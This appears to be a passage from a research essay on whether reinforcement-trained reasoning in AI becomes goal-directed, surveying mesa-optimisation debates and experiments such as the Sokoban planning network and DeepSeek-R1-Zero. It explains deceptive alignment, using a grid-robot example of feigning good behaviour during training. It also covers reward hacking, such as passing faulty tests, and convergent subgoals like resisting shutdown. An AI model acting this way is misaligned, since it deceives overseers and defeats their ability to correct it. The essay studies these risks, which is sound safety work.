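A language model uses the same network to write its reasoning and its tool calls, so what it learns about choosing thoughts can affect what it does. At first, the thought "How will this be scored?" might only lead to more careful reasoning. Once the model can open files, the same thought might lead it to look for the file that contains the tests. But using one network for both doesn't guarantee that the model's thoughts and actions serve the same objective. A model could plan its reasoning carefully and still act by habit in some respects, for example by always asking permission before it deletes anything. Developers can also see actions more easily than thoughts, and can penalize them directly. How far a way of thinking carries over into action is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

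If all five premises hold, training produces a mesa-optimiser that plans within its task, possibly for an objective that its developers didn't intend. These premises alone don't show that it has a goal beyond the task, or that every internal search is dangerous. Byrnes disagrees with Hubinger on the second point.

### Searches that stay inside the algorithm

Byrnes thinks the danger depends on whether a system chooses its computations for their effects on the outside world, so he treats predictive learning and reinforcement learning very differently.

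In predictive learning, a model makes a guess, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the guess and what actually happened. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to guess the next word of a text, someone had already written that word, so the guess could not change it. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions affect what happens next, and training reinforces actions whose effects raise reward.

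The two methods also differ in how training computes an update. Let f(θ) be the error that the algorithm specifies for a model with weights θ, and F(θ) the error that the computer records. They are normally equal. But suppose that, for certain weights, running the model disturbs the computer's memory and corrupts the recorded error. (Attackers can do something like this with row-hammer, which accesses one part of memory so often that bits flip in a neighboring part.) The usual training method for predictive models calculates the slope of f, using the equations of the intended algorithm. So it might reach the corrupting weights by chance, but as Byrnes points out, it has no tendency to keep them or refine the exploit. Trial and error would tend to do both, because it responds to F. Policy gradients share this weakness, since they multiply each update by the recorded reward, even if that reward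 was corrupted.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes two kinds of processing. In "within-universe processing", no step becomes more likely because of its expected effects outside the algorithm. The same steps would happen for the same reasons if the program ran in a sealed bunker. In "4th-wall-breaking processing", some steps do become more likely because of outside effects, even if the system never explicitly predicts them. A physical robot that moves an arm, gets a reward and becomes more likely to move the arm again is an example. A simulated robot that learns in the same way isn't, because everything that affects its reward happens within the simulation. By the same reasoning, a model that learns arithmetic from an automatic checker resembles the simulated robot, while one that learns by sending messages to real people resembles the physical one.

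Byrnes expects predictive models to contain mesa-optimisers but isn't worried by them. A model might search through several ways of processing its data and pick the one that looks best by some internal criterion. If the criterion is poor, the model predicts badly until training corrects it. To start manipulating the world, the model would have to treat its own computations as events with outside consequences, and he sees nothing in predictive training that would reward a first small step towards this. He calls this a low-confidence hunch. The barrier to manipulation isn't perfect, since some people who suspect they live in a simulation may try to influence whoever runs it. A predictive model that imagines such a person in enough detail might also carry out the hacking steps it imagines.

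Hubinger objected in the comments that deception doesn't have to break the fourth wall, because a deceptive model does well in training in the intended way, by giving good answers. He also thought Byrnes relied too much on what training rewards. Hubinger expects deception mainly because a deceptive model might be a simple solution, and training could find it for that reason without rewarding deception itself.

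Byrnes accepted that this could happen in reinforcement learning, where a robot that can't plan in the real world would score terribly. But he argued that a predictive model doesn't need to plan real-world actions, so a model without this ability should be simpler and predict just as well. Hubinger answered that planning may develop from abilities that good prediction needs anyway, such as modeling the world and searching among strategies, in which case a model couldn't simply leave it out. Experiments could in principle test this part of their disagreement. If researchers found that networks trained only to predict could plan real-world actions with almost no further training, that would support Hubinger.

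Whether Byrnes is right about prediction matters less for reasoning models than it might seem, because developers train them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. His reassurance about prediction does not extend to reinforcement learning, where he accepts that each improvement in a model's deceptive planning can often earn it a higher score.

### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

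Alex Turner, who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in 2022 that people misunderstand what reward does. He described reward as a number that the training procedure uses to change the network, making certain computations more likely in certain situations. He argued that the network need not represent reward at all.

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room, pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations active at those moments, which recognize trash and move the gripper. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward, and the robot would decide by the standards it did learn, which concern trash. Pressing the button would also strengthen button-pressing, which a robot that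 cares about tidying has reason to avoid.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume the learner explores everything, while real learners leave most options untried. A person who explored everything would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, if it was rewarding enough. Turner also rejects the argument that training must select for reward-seekers because they get the most reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything else that reliably accompanies reward, such as a tidy room.

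Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Experimenters can test whether a particular model is a reward optimizer by offering it this choice, although the result could be misleading if the model recognizes the experiment.

Turner also objects to the word "agent". Researchers in the field use it for anything that reinforcement learning produces, which he compares to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before finding out who did it. The neutral term is "policy", which leaves open whether the system plans. The use of "agent" dates to at least 1995, long before modern neural networks, so it can't have come from evidence about what training does to them. Turner considered several reasons for thinking that reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce planners, and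 found most of them weak. One is that people use it for games and robots, which seem to call for autonomy, but they use it there because it works, and that is little evidence of what goes on inside the network. Another is that a policy's behavior determines its later training data, which might help it link its choices over time, but he considers his own thoughts on this too vague to count for much. He still leans toward the view that reinforcement learning leads networks to combine abilities from earlier training in pursuit of goals, but he doesn't think it is much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network's weights.

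Turner pictures a capable system with no overall objective as a large collection of heuristics, each active in certain contexts, at least in the early and middle stages of training. Some could be about thinking itself, such as "if stuck, try another method". Enough of these heuristics might handle hard problems without any part of the system comparing predicted results. In a later retrospective, he wrote that he didn't expect the networks themselves to be agents, and that the most important systems would probably be language models combined with tools and surrounding software. The combined system could still be harmful even if the network isn't an agent, since a short program can repeatedly prompt a model for the next step toward a goal.

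### Replies to Turner

Turner's mechanism makes reward-seeking more plausible than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that if a system is thinking about reward when it receives some, training will strengthen that way of thinking. His tidying robot had no such thoughts to strengthen. A language model, however, is trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning, so it can easily produce the thought "How will this be scored?" Reports on frontier models include cases of such reasoning. Training would then strengthen the thought in the way he describes. It could remain a habit that triggers some useful checks, but it could also become the first step in a plan.

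Critics also point to cases where doing the task correctly doesn't get the highest score. If the tests for a program contain an error, a model that aims to write a correct program will sometimes fail them, so a model that aims to pass the tests will do better. Training should therefore favor aiming to pass the tests, if the model understands its situation well enough. The two aims would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which it rarely does.

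The main reply to this argument is about timing. In a model's first training examples, reward and task completion may coincide almost perfectly, so the model could adopt the task as its aim. By the time it can see how to get reward without doing the task, it may also understand that doing so would change its aims, and so avoid it. Neither side can settle this by argument, because it depends on how often reward and task completion diverge in training and on what the model has already learned when it first encounters such a case, both of which developers could measure.

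Another reply uses a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A network with no memory learns to pull left, and if training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left forever. A different network receives a record of its past rewards as input and is trained in an environment where the reward sometimes switches levers. After a switch, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes, even though its weights are fixed. The training method had no model of the environment, but it produced a policy that keeps track of where the reward is.

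This does show that a trained policy might plan even if the training method doesn't. It is less clear that the network has reward as its goal. The critic who offered the example notes that once training has solved the problem, a one-line rule can replace the network: count recent rewards, and switch levers if there are too few. That rule is a habit because it makes no prediction, but from outside it looks like a search for reward. An experimenter could distinguish a planner from the rule by telling the system that the levers have just swapped. A planner that understands the message can change levers at once, while the rule has to lose a few times first. But if such messages appeared in training, following them might be a habit too.

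Even if Turner is entirely right about reward, that does not refute the mesa-optimisation argument, which is that a trained system might search for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one used in training. The system's objective could be to find red doors or tidy rooms, for example. Contributors to the 2019 paper replied to Turner that it already assumed nobody knows how to make a system pursue a specified reward. His critique weakens the prediction that powerful systems will seize control of their reward signal more than it weakens the general worry about unintended goals. To answer the general worry, a critic has to show that habits suffice without goal-directed search, or that whatever goals arise will be limited.

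### Whether goals end with the episode

One important limit is that a model might plan for an unintended objective that concerns only the present episode. Such a model might cheat on the tests for one program, which would be a real problem, but it would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain something next month.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the more serious possibility as deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective performs well in training because it predicts that this will serve its objective later. In their example, a robot on a small grid is trained to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training can modify the robot after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first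 two runs, its objective stays the same, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

The robot's strategy depends on three conditions: its objective has to extend across changes to its weights, it has to know that training is selecting it by some standard and roughly what that standard is, and it has to expect the threat of modification to end. If the robot cared only about the current run, it would go to B immediately, and training would correct it. This is why an objective that lasts beyond the episode is central to the most alarming scenarios.

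There is a good case that training won't normally produce objectives that extend beyond an episode, since benefits that come later earn no reward. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear what would encourage an objective that extends across updates. They think the most plausible cause is a training setup that requires one, for example because actions have permanent effects on later episodes. Developers can avoid some of these setups, though perhaps not if they want systems that can manage months-long projects.

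The counterargument is that a goal could persist even if training never rewards persistence. Hubinger's point about simplicity could apply here, since "make the program work" might be simpler to represent than "make the program work, but only until this conversation ends". If both goals lead to the same behavior in training, they receive the same reward. The 2019 paper adds that a goal could become fixed once the model has become deceptive. Such a model does whatever training rewards, so its underlying objective hardly affects its behavior, and training does little to change that objective.

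Episodes might also stop being a useful limit on a system's goals. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes another way to build a goal-directed system, in which programmers write the planner rather than relying on training to discover one. They then use reward to steer the planner while it learns. The system may also run continuously, so that its whole existence is a single episode. A goal that ends with the episode would then last as long as the system does.

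If a model never gave up present reward for a later gain when it had the chance, that would be reassuring about that model and those gains. The evidence would be weaker if the model could detect that it was being tested.

### Training for original research

A model might also acquire lasting goals because the thinking needed for difficult work tends to produce them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an argument of this kind to Holden Karnofsky in late 2022, after reading drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes both men's positions, and Soares reviewed the description.

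Both men think that training AI systems mainly on outcomes, to do creative work that people can't do, encourages them to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, keeping options open and not being turned off. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals. Both also think that this training would teach systems to avoid obviously dangerous actions only where overseers could notice and penalize them. They disagree about whether a gentler method would be safe.

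Karnofsky proposed a method he considered close to the safe end. Developers would build a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it had the raw ability to do AI alignment research. They would then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, called Alice. Alice can also pursue useful subgoals, but she doesn't kill people to get research funding, so a perfect copy of her behavior would be safe.

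Soares doubts that training would produce such a copy. He argues that the model first learns shallow facts about Alice, such as her favorite color or her habit of studying one neuron in a network after another. These facts don't help it predict what she does once she has studied all the neurons and has no plan for what comes next. That requires more general patterns, such as reconsidering the goal, gaining understanding and options, and removing obstacles. The model needs these patterns for its imitation of her research to make progress, and once it has them, it will keep using them when it goes beyond anything Alice has done.

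He thinks the patterns that keep Alice safe are harder to learn. Human behavior is full of examples of people pursuing useful subgoals, and these generalize well. Good conduct is more ambiguous evidence of a person's values. Even if Alice secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, she still wouldn't rob strangers, because it would be a bad way to do it. So the model can predict most of what she does without learning her values. If the model makes a mistake in pursuing options or resources, it can also detect that it isn't getting them. It gets no similar signal when it has misunderstood what Alice would refuse to do.

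Research also requires a kind of reflection that can change goals. According to a commenter on the exchange, when an approach fails, researchers ask what it was meant to achieve and how else they could achieve it. A model working on the problem about squares that differ by 105 might give up trial and error and find factoring this way. But it could also ask what the right answer was meant to achieve. If it wanted the answer in order to get a high score, it might look for another way to get the score. The commenter still gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares does, because they thought finding useful partial theories is more central to research than letting go of failed ones.

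Karnofsky has two main doubts. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to make a model avoid egregious acts, which is a much lower standard than having good values. He also thinks research ability could be narrower than Soares imagines, so a system might do excellent alignment work while remaining "dumb in many ways" and doing little of the kind of reflection that alters its aims. His own experience of creative work doesn't match Soares's description of it. He also believes that several machine learning researchers who reject the underlying intuition have understood it, though he isn't confident of this.

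Soares put his confidence in the argument at about 85%, largely because of a game he had played against himself. One side proposes a way the trained model could go wrong, the other names something in the training data that would have corrected it, and they continue until one of them has to suggest something far-fetched. Soares kept finding that the pessimistic side won. Karnofsky could imagine reaching perhaps 70% after much more thought, but he didn't fully trust Soares's judgment of the game. They did not report playing it against each other, which would have been more informative than one person playing both sides.

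The disagreement about research ability is easier to test. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if AI systems, trained roughly as they were in 2023, became the main contributors to good alignment papers while still reasoning badly in many areas and showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares agreed that there could be clear signals like these but was less hopeful about getting one, because he considers much existing alignment research hopeless and the two might disagree about what counts as good. Karnofsky could suggest no similar test for the disagreement about avoiding dangerous actions. Soares thinks the failures would appear only in situations very unlike training,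 such as when a system first has enough insight to take over the world.

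## Experiments on what networks learn when thinking is rewarded

The argument that learned thinking becomes goal-directed requires that reward can produce a planner in a network that wasn't built with one. This has happened in at least one network, which is small enough that researchers have traced much of how its planning works.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained networks on it with model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that the networks had no simulator of the game and no built-in procedure for trying out moves in advance. In their design, the network's memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for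 each square in each of three layers. The network updates each list using the lists of neighboring squares, and it runs through the three layers three times before every move.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) closely reproduced this setup. The network loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Planning is rewarded only through better play.

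Guez and colleagues argued that their network planned. Their evidence was that it learned from relatively little data, handled different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. But a large set of habits might produce the same behavior, so Bush, Chung and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them, and they looked for all three inside the network.

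The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". These facts describe what the player goes on to do, so an experimenter can check them only after the game. Probes that used the activations did far better than probes that used the board itself. Each activation probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle on its own, so the network must already have represented the information. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

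A network could represent its future moves without using that information to choose them. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

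These levels were simple, but Taufeeque and colleagues got similar results on hard ones. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations it read made the box move in the requested direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were requests for moves that would have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted the attempt as successful if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one.

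### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square, and 59 of them represent routes. For example, a high value in one of these might mean that a box goes right from that square. Erasing what the route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

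The network starts with short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets. Patterns in its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along any route that runs into a wall and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes for the same box conflict, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The weights encode which square each move leads to, so they contain part of a model of the game. When the researchers strengthened these patterns by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

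This is within-task planning, because the network's next move depends on a stored route that runs many moves ahead, and the network drops the route if it leads into a wall. The network picks moves because of where they lead, although planning is itself a habit here. It runs the same planning procedure on every level because that procedure earned reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that the network shows that mesa-optimisers exist. Whether they are right depends on how strictly we define search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network calculates a value for each complete plan and picks the plan with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. The 2025 study did find competition between routes. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the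 connections responsible, both stayed active. So the network does select among options by an internal standard, but the standard is how strongly each option is activated, and the options are often only pieces of a plan.

That internal standard also differs from the reward. The network loses 0.1 points for every step, yet the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This is a small, harmless example of an objective that agrees with the reward in normal play but not when someone interferes, and it doesn't extend beyond the current level.

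The results also suggest that training can produce a planner in small steps, by gradually improving a crude one. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read a saved version's routes, the more that version gained from extra time to compute. However, the design made this easier than it might be elsewhere. The network's memory has a place for every square, and a move affects only nearby squares, so extending a route is a simple local operation. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

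### Walking in circles to gain time

Extra thinking time improves both the network's plan and its success rate. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the routes read by their probes predicted the player's later moves steadily better. In the 2024 study, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7% (the 2025 paper reports the same gain from ten steps). The levels that benefited were often ones where an obvious early move was a mistake. Without the extra time, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

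The network also learned to give itself extra time to think. It can't choose to stand still, but at the start of a level the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points and doesn't change the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when the player began to circle. During circling, it improved by 0.96 points per step on a 100-point scale of probe accuracy, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other games. Giving the network six penalty-free steps to think removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, it often stood still instead of circling.

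Circling is an external action that gives the network more time to think, and the network learned it only because it led to more reward later. This doesn't show that the network predicts how much more thinking would help, since a simple rule such as "walk in a circle while the routes are unclear" would fit the evidence equally well. The network plans its box moves, but its choice of when to keep thinking may be only a habit.

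### Learning when to stop

Other experiments let a system choose directly how much to compute and charge it for doing so. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, built a policy that can process a situation up to eight times before it acts. After each pass, part of the network outputs a probability of stopping. If this is 0.2 after one pass and 0.5 after two, the chance of stopping after exactly two is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The training method treats the number of passes d and the external action a as one choice, with probability

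p(a, d) = q(d) × π_d(a)

where q(d) is the chance of stopping after d passes and π_d(a) is the chance of then taking action a. If the result is better than expected, training makes both the stopping point and the action more likely. A penalty proportional to the expected number of passes discourages needless computation.

Suppose a tenth of situations are hard and need eight passes, the rest need one, and stopping after d passes in a hard situation loses Δ(1 − d/8), for some amount Δ. A policy that can tell the two kinds apart averages 1.7 passes and loses nothing. Salla and Stepputtis prove that any stopping rule that ignores the situation and averages no more than 1.7 passes loses at least 0.1 × Δ × (1 − 1.7/8), or about 0.08Δ. This comparison assumes an ideal policy, and a real one has to learn which situations are hard.

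The gains in practice were modest. Across twelve tasks, mostly in simulated robotics and navigation, the policy averaged 3.3 passes. It scored higher than the best policy that used a fixed number of passes on seven tasks, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. It tied on one and did worse on four.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from thinking at the right moments. On a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, letting the policy choose when to stop raised the score from 0.421 to 0.472, but it also raised the average number of passes from 1 to 3.6. A separately trained policy that always used four passes scored 0.491. A test that forced the policy to stop after one pass gives better evidence that timing matters. Stopping early hurt performance more in situations where the policy normally used many passes than in randomly chosen ones, though the average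 difference shrank from 0.046 to 0.012 once the researchers removed the same total computation in both cases.

In this experiment, the network learned a habit shaped by reward. It learned to predict reward after each pass, but the part that decides when to stop doesn't use those predictions. Salla and Stepputtis show that replacing the predictions in a trained policy doesn't change when it stops.

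In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an Atari-playing agent to choose both a move and how long to repeat it, from 5 to 40 frames, before looking at the screen again. Each decision reduced its reward by a fixed amount, set for each game at an ordinary agent's average reward per decision. The new agent made 3.6 decisions per second, compared with the ordinary agent's 12, and scored higher on 75% of the 46 games. Both agents trained on the same number of decisions, so the new one saw more of each game. This may have helped it score higher, but the researchers didn't find that the games with the biggest savings in decisions also had the biggest gains in score.

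This player is consequentialist by design, like the learned policies of Callaway and colleagues. It estimates the future reward for every combination of move and duration, subtracts a penalty for deciding, and usually picks the combination with the highest result. In that limited sense, it plans its own computation within a task. But the designers built in this comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that reward would have produced it.

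### When the world doesn't wait

In both of those experiments, the designers had to choose how large a penalty to put on thinking. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using games that continue while the player thinks. A program similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, searches through future moves, and a small network called a gate sets how long the search runs. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate can set a search of one to four frames, and a fast policy that doesn't search makes the moves until the search finishes. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board stays the same during the search, but the player's clock runs down.

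The researchers trained the search program first, froze it, and then trained only the gate, using the ordinary game reward. The gate did better than any fixed search time in all five games:

| Game | Best fixed search time | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (expected score) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
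| Speed Go (expected score) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, this is cleaner evidence that the gate times its searches well than the robot-arm result. The search program runs 32 simulations in every frame whatever the gate chooses, so the gain can't come from more computation overall. The gate's choices also make sense. In Pac-Man it reacts at once when a ghost is close and searches longest when the ghosts are far away. In Tetris it reacts at once on a nearly empty board and searches longer on a crowded one. In Snake it chooses a three-frame search 13.5% of the time just after the snake has eaten and grown, compared with 3.2% at other times.

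The whole system plans within its task, but people wrote the search procedure. The gate, the part that learned when to think, decides in a single quick pass. Its inputs include the search program's estimate of how well the game is going, but it doesn't have to predict what another frame of search would add. It could work entirely by habits such as "crowded board, search longer". Such habits are useful because planning how long to search would use up the time the gate is meant to save.

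### Rewarding attention directly

Attention is harder to train by reward than stopping, because a language model doesn't draw its attention at random as it draws tokens. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, nevertheless add a term for attention to the usual training on tokens. For each token in an answer, they record how the network's last layer distributes its attention over everything that came before. As training changes the network, they measure how far the new distribution p has moved from the recorded one, p_old, and multiply the distance D by the answer's advantage A:

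L = E[A × D(p, p_old)]

Training reduces L. If the answer was good, A is positive, so training keeps the attention close to what it was. If the answer was bad, A is negative, and training pushes the attention further away.

Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and video as well as text, did better when trained with this method than with ordinary GRPO on all eight image tests and six of seven video tests. On V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in a picture, the original model scored 70.7, GRPO lowered this to 68.6, and the new method raised it to 73.3. On questions about charts, the original model scored 84.0, compared with 81.7 after GRPO and 86.4 after the new method. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

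In another version, the model was trained to answer immediately, without written reasoning. It still beat GRPO with written reasoning on five of the seven video tests. This shows that training on reward can improve a model's answers without producing a chain of thought for an inspector to read. However, the ordinary training on answer tokens also continued, so attention may not explain all of the improvement.

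The method is less like trial and error than its name suggests, because it doesn't try alternative attention patterns and compare them, as sampling does for tokens. When an update starts, the current and recorded attention are identical, so the attention term in Li and colleagues' formula has a slope of zero and no effect until something else changes the attention. It can then preserve a pattern that accompanied a good answer or amplify a drift away from one that accompanied a bad answer. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model predicts what it would gain by attending elsewhere, so the experiment demonstrates only a habit of attention.

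Outcome reward gives every token the same credit, and some related methods use attention to decide which tokens deserve more. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records which parts of an image a frozen copy of the model attends to when it reads the correct answer, and compares them with the parts the model attends to while producing each token of its own answer. The comparison affects how much credit each token gets. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly uses attention patterns to adjust the credit for each token in text. Neither method trains attention directly, so attention changes only as a side effect.

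### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known public experiment with large language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. They applied GRPO without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. They used a template to prompt it to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked the answers against known results or by running code. It rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for following the format. The researchers didn't use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because they were concerned about reward hacking.

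On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model also began to recheck its earlier steps and try other approaches. In one often-quoted case, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and began to re-evaluate the solution. The reasoning was sometimes hard to read and mixed several languages.

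This is roughly what Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts for a model that can already produce useful thoughts. But longer answers and more checking don't show that the model predicts what its thoughts will achieve. It might stop and reconsider because it expects the current approach to fail, or because training reinforced writing "wait" after a certain kind of messy equation. The researchers didn't change anything inside the model to find out which, as others did with the Sokoban network. The experiment therefore shows that reward shaped how the model thinks, and its results are compatible with planning.

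### How much of this the training added

Critics soon argued that the training had done less than it seemed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth in answer length to the original GRPO rule, under which a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, so wrong answers can grow longer. Removing this difference, along with the division by the standard deviation, made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

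Researchers found that the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero already wrote passages in which it questioned and rechecked its work, so reinforcement learning can't have created this behavior from nothing. The trained model's answers were not reliably more accurate when they contained such passages, which is some evidence that part of the rechecking is a verbal habit.

A base model's existing behavior can strongly affect what it learns. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, from the Qwen and Llama families, on a number puzzle. The Qwen model, which already tended to check results and back out of dead ends, improved much more than the Llama model, which rarely did either. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on examples of these behaviors, it improved about as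 much as the Qwen model, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. This fits the mathematics of policy gradients, which can reinforce only thoughts that the model produces during training.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the broadest criticism, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On a set of mathematics problems, the base version of one 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

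Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 60% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average for a single attempt rises from 31% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, while the trained model never solves the hard one. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

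One reply is that a model given many attempts has many chances to guess. Competition answers are often small whole numbers, and a base model may reach the right one through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems, even with very large numbers of attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model can spot errors.

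Another reply is that the critics studied training runs that were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025) trained a small reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine more than two, but a model that learned the same combinations by imitation didn't. Because the operations were invented, the model can't have seen these problems in its original training text.

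These results suggest that short training on familiar problems mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that longer or more carefully designed training can add new combinations of them. It is still unclear how much such training adds in the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the companies don't release the base versions it requires. There is also no sharp line between the two effects. A base model that finds a solution once in a million attempts can technically produce it, but too rarely for the solution to be useful.

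Whether reasoning becomes goal-directed depends less than one might expect on whether training teaches models new ways of thinking or only makes existing ones more common. Base models can already write passable plans, so even the second kind of training could turn a model that sometimes plans into one that usually does.

### Training a model to meet a length budget

In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, length was a by-product of training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1: Controlling How Long A Reasoning Model Thinks With Reinforcement Learning*, made it part of the task. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question, varied the number, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward:

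reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A right answer that misses the requested length by 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length gets 0. In a second version, the requested length is an upper limit, so the model can stop early on easy problems.

On mathematics problems, the trained model missed the requested length by about 3% on average. At the same length, it was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than a model whose reasoning the researchers either cut off or prolonged by adding the word "Wait". So it had learned both to stop on time and to reason well within a small token limit. With more tokens, it wrote more passages that checked or corrected earlier steps.

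Learned habits can also explain how a model keeps its reasoning close to the requested length. A small number in the instruction could trigger a brief style, and the model could follow a rule such as "start to conclude when the text is nearly long enough". It would show planning only if it chose one method because it predicted that another wouldn't fit the budget. In the problem about squares that differ by 105, trial and error needs far more tokens than factoring to find all four pairs. A planner with a tight budget would factor from the start, while one with a generous budget could use either method. Even this behavior would be convincing evidence of planning only on problems unlike those in training.

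## Tests of whether trained reasoning pursues goals

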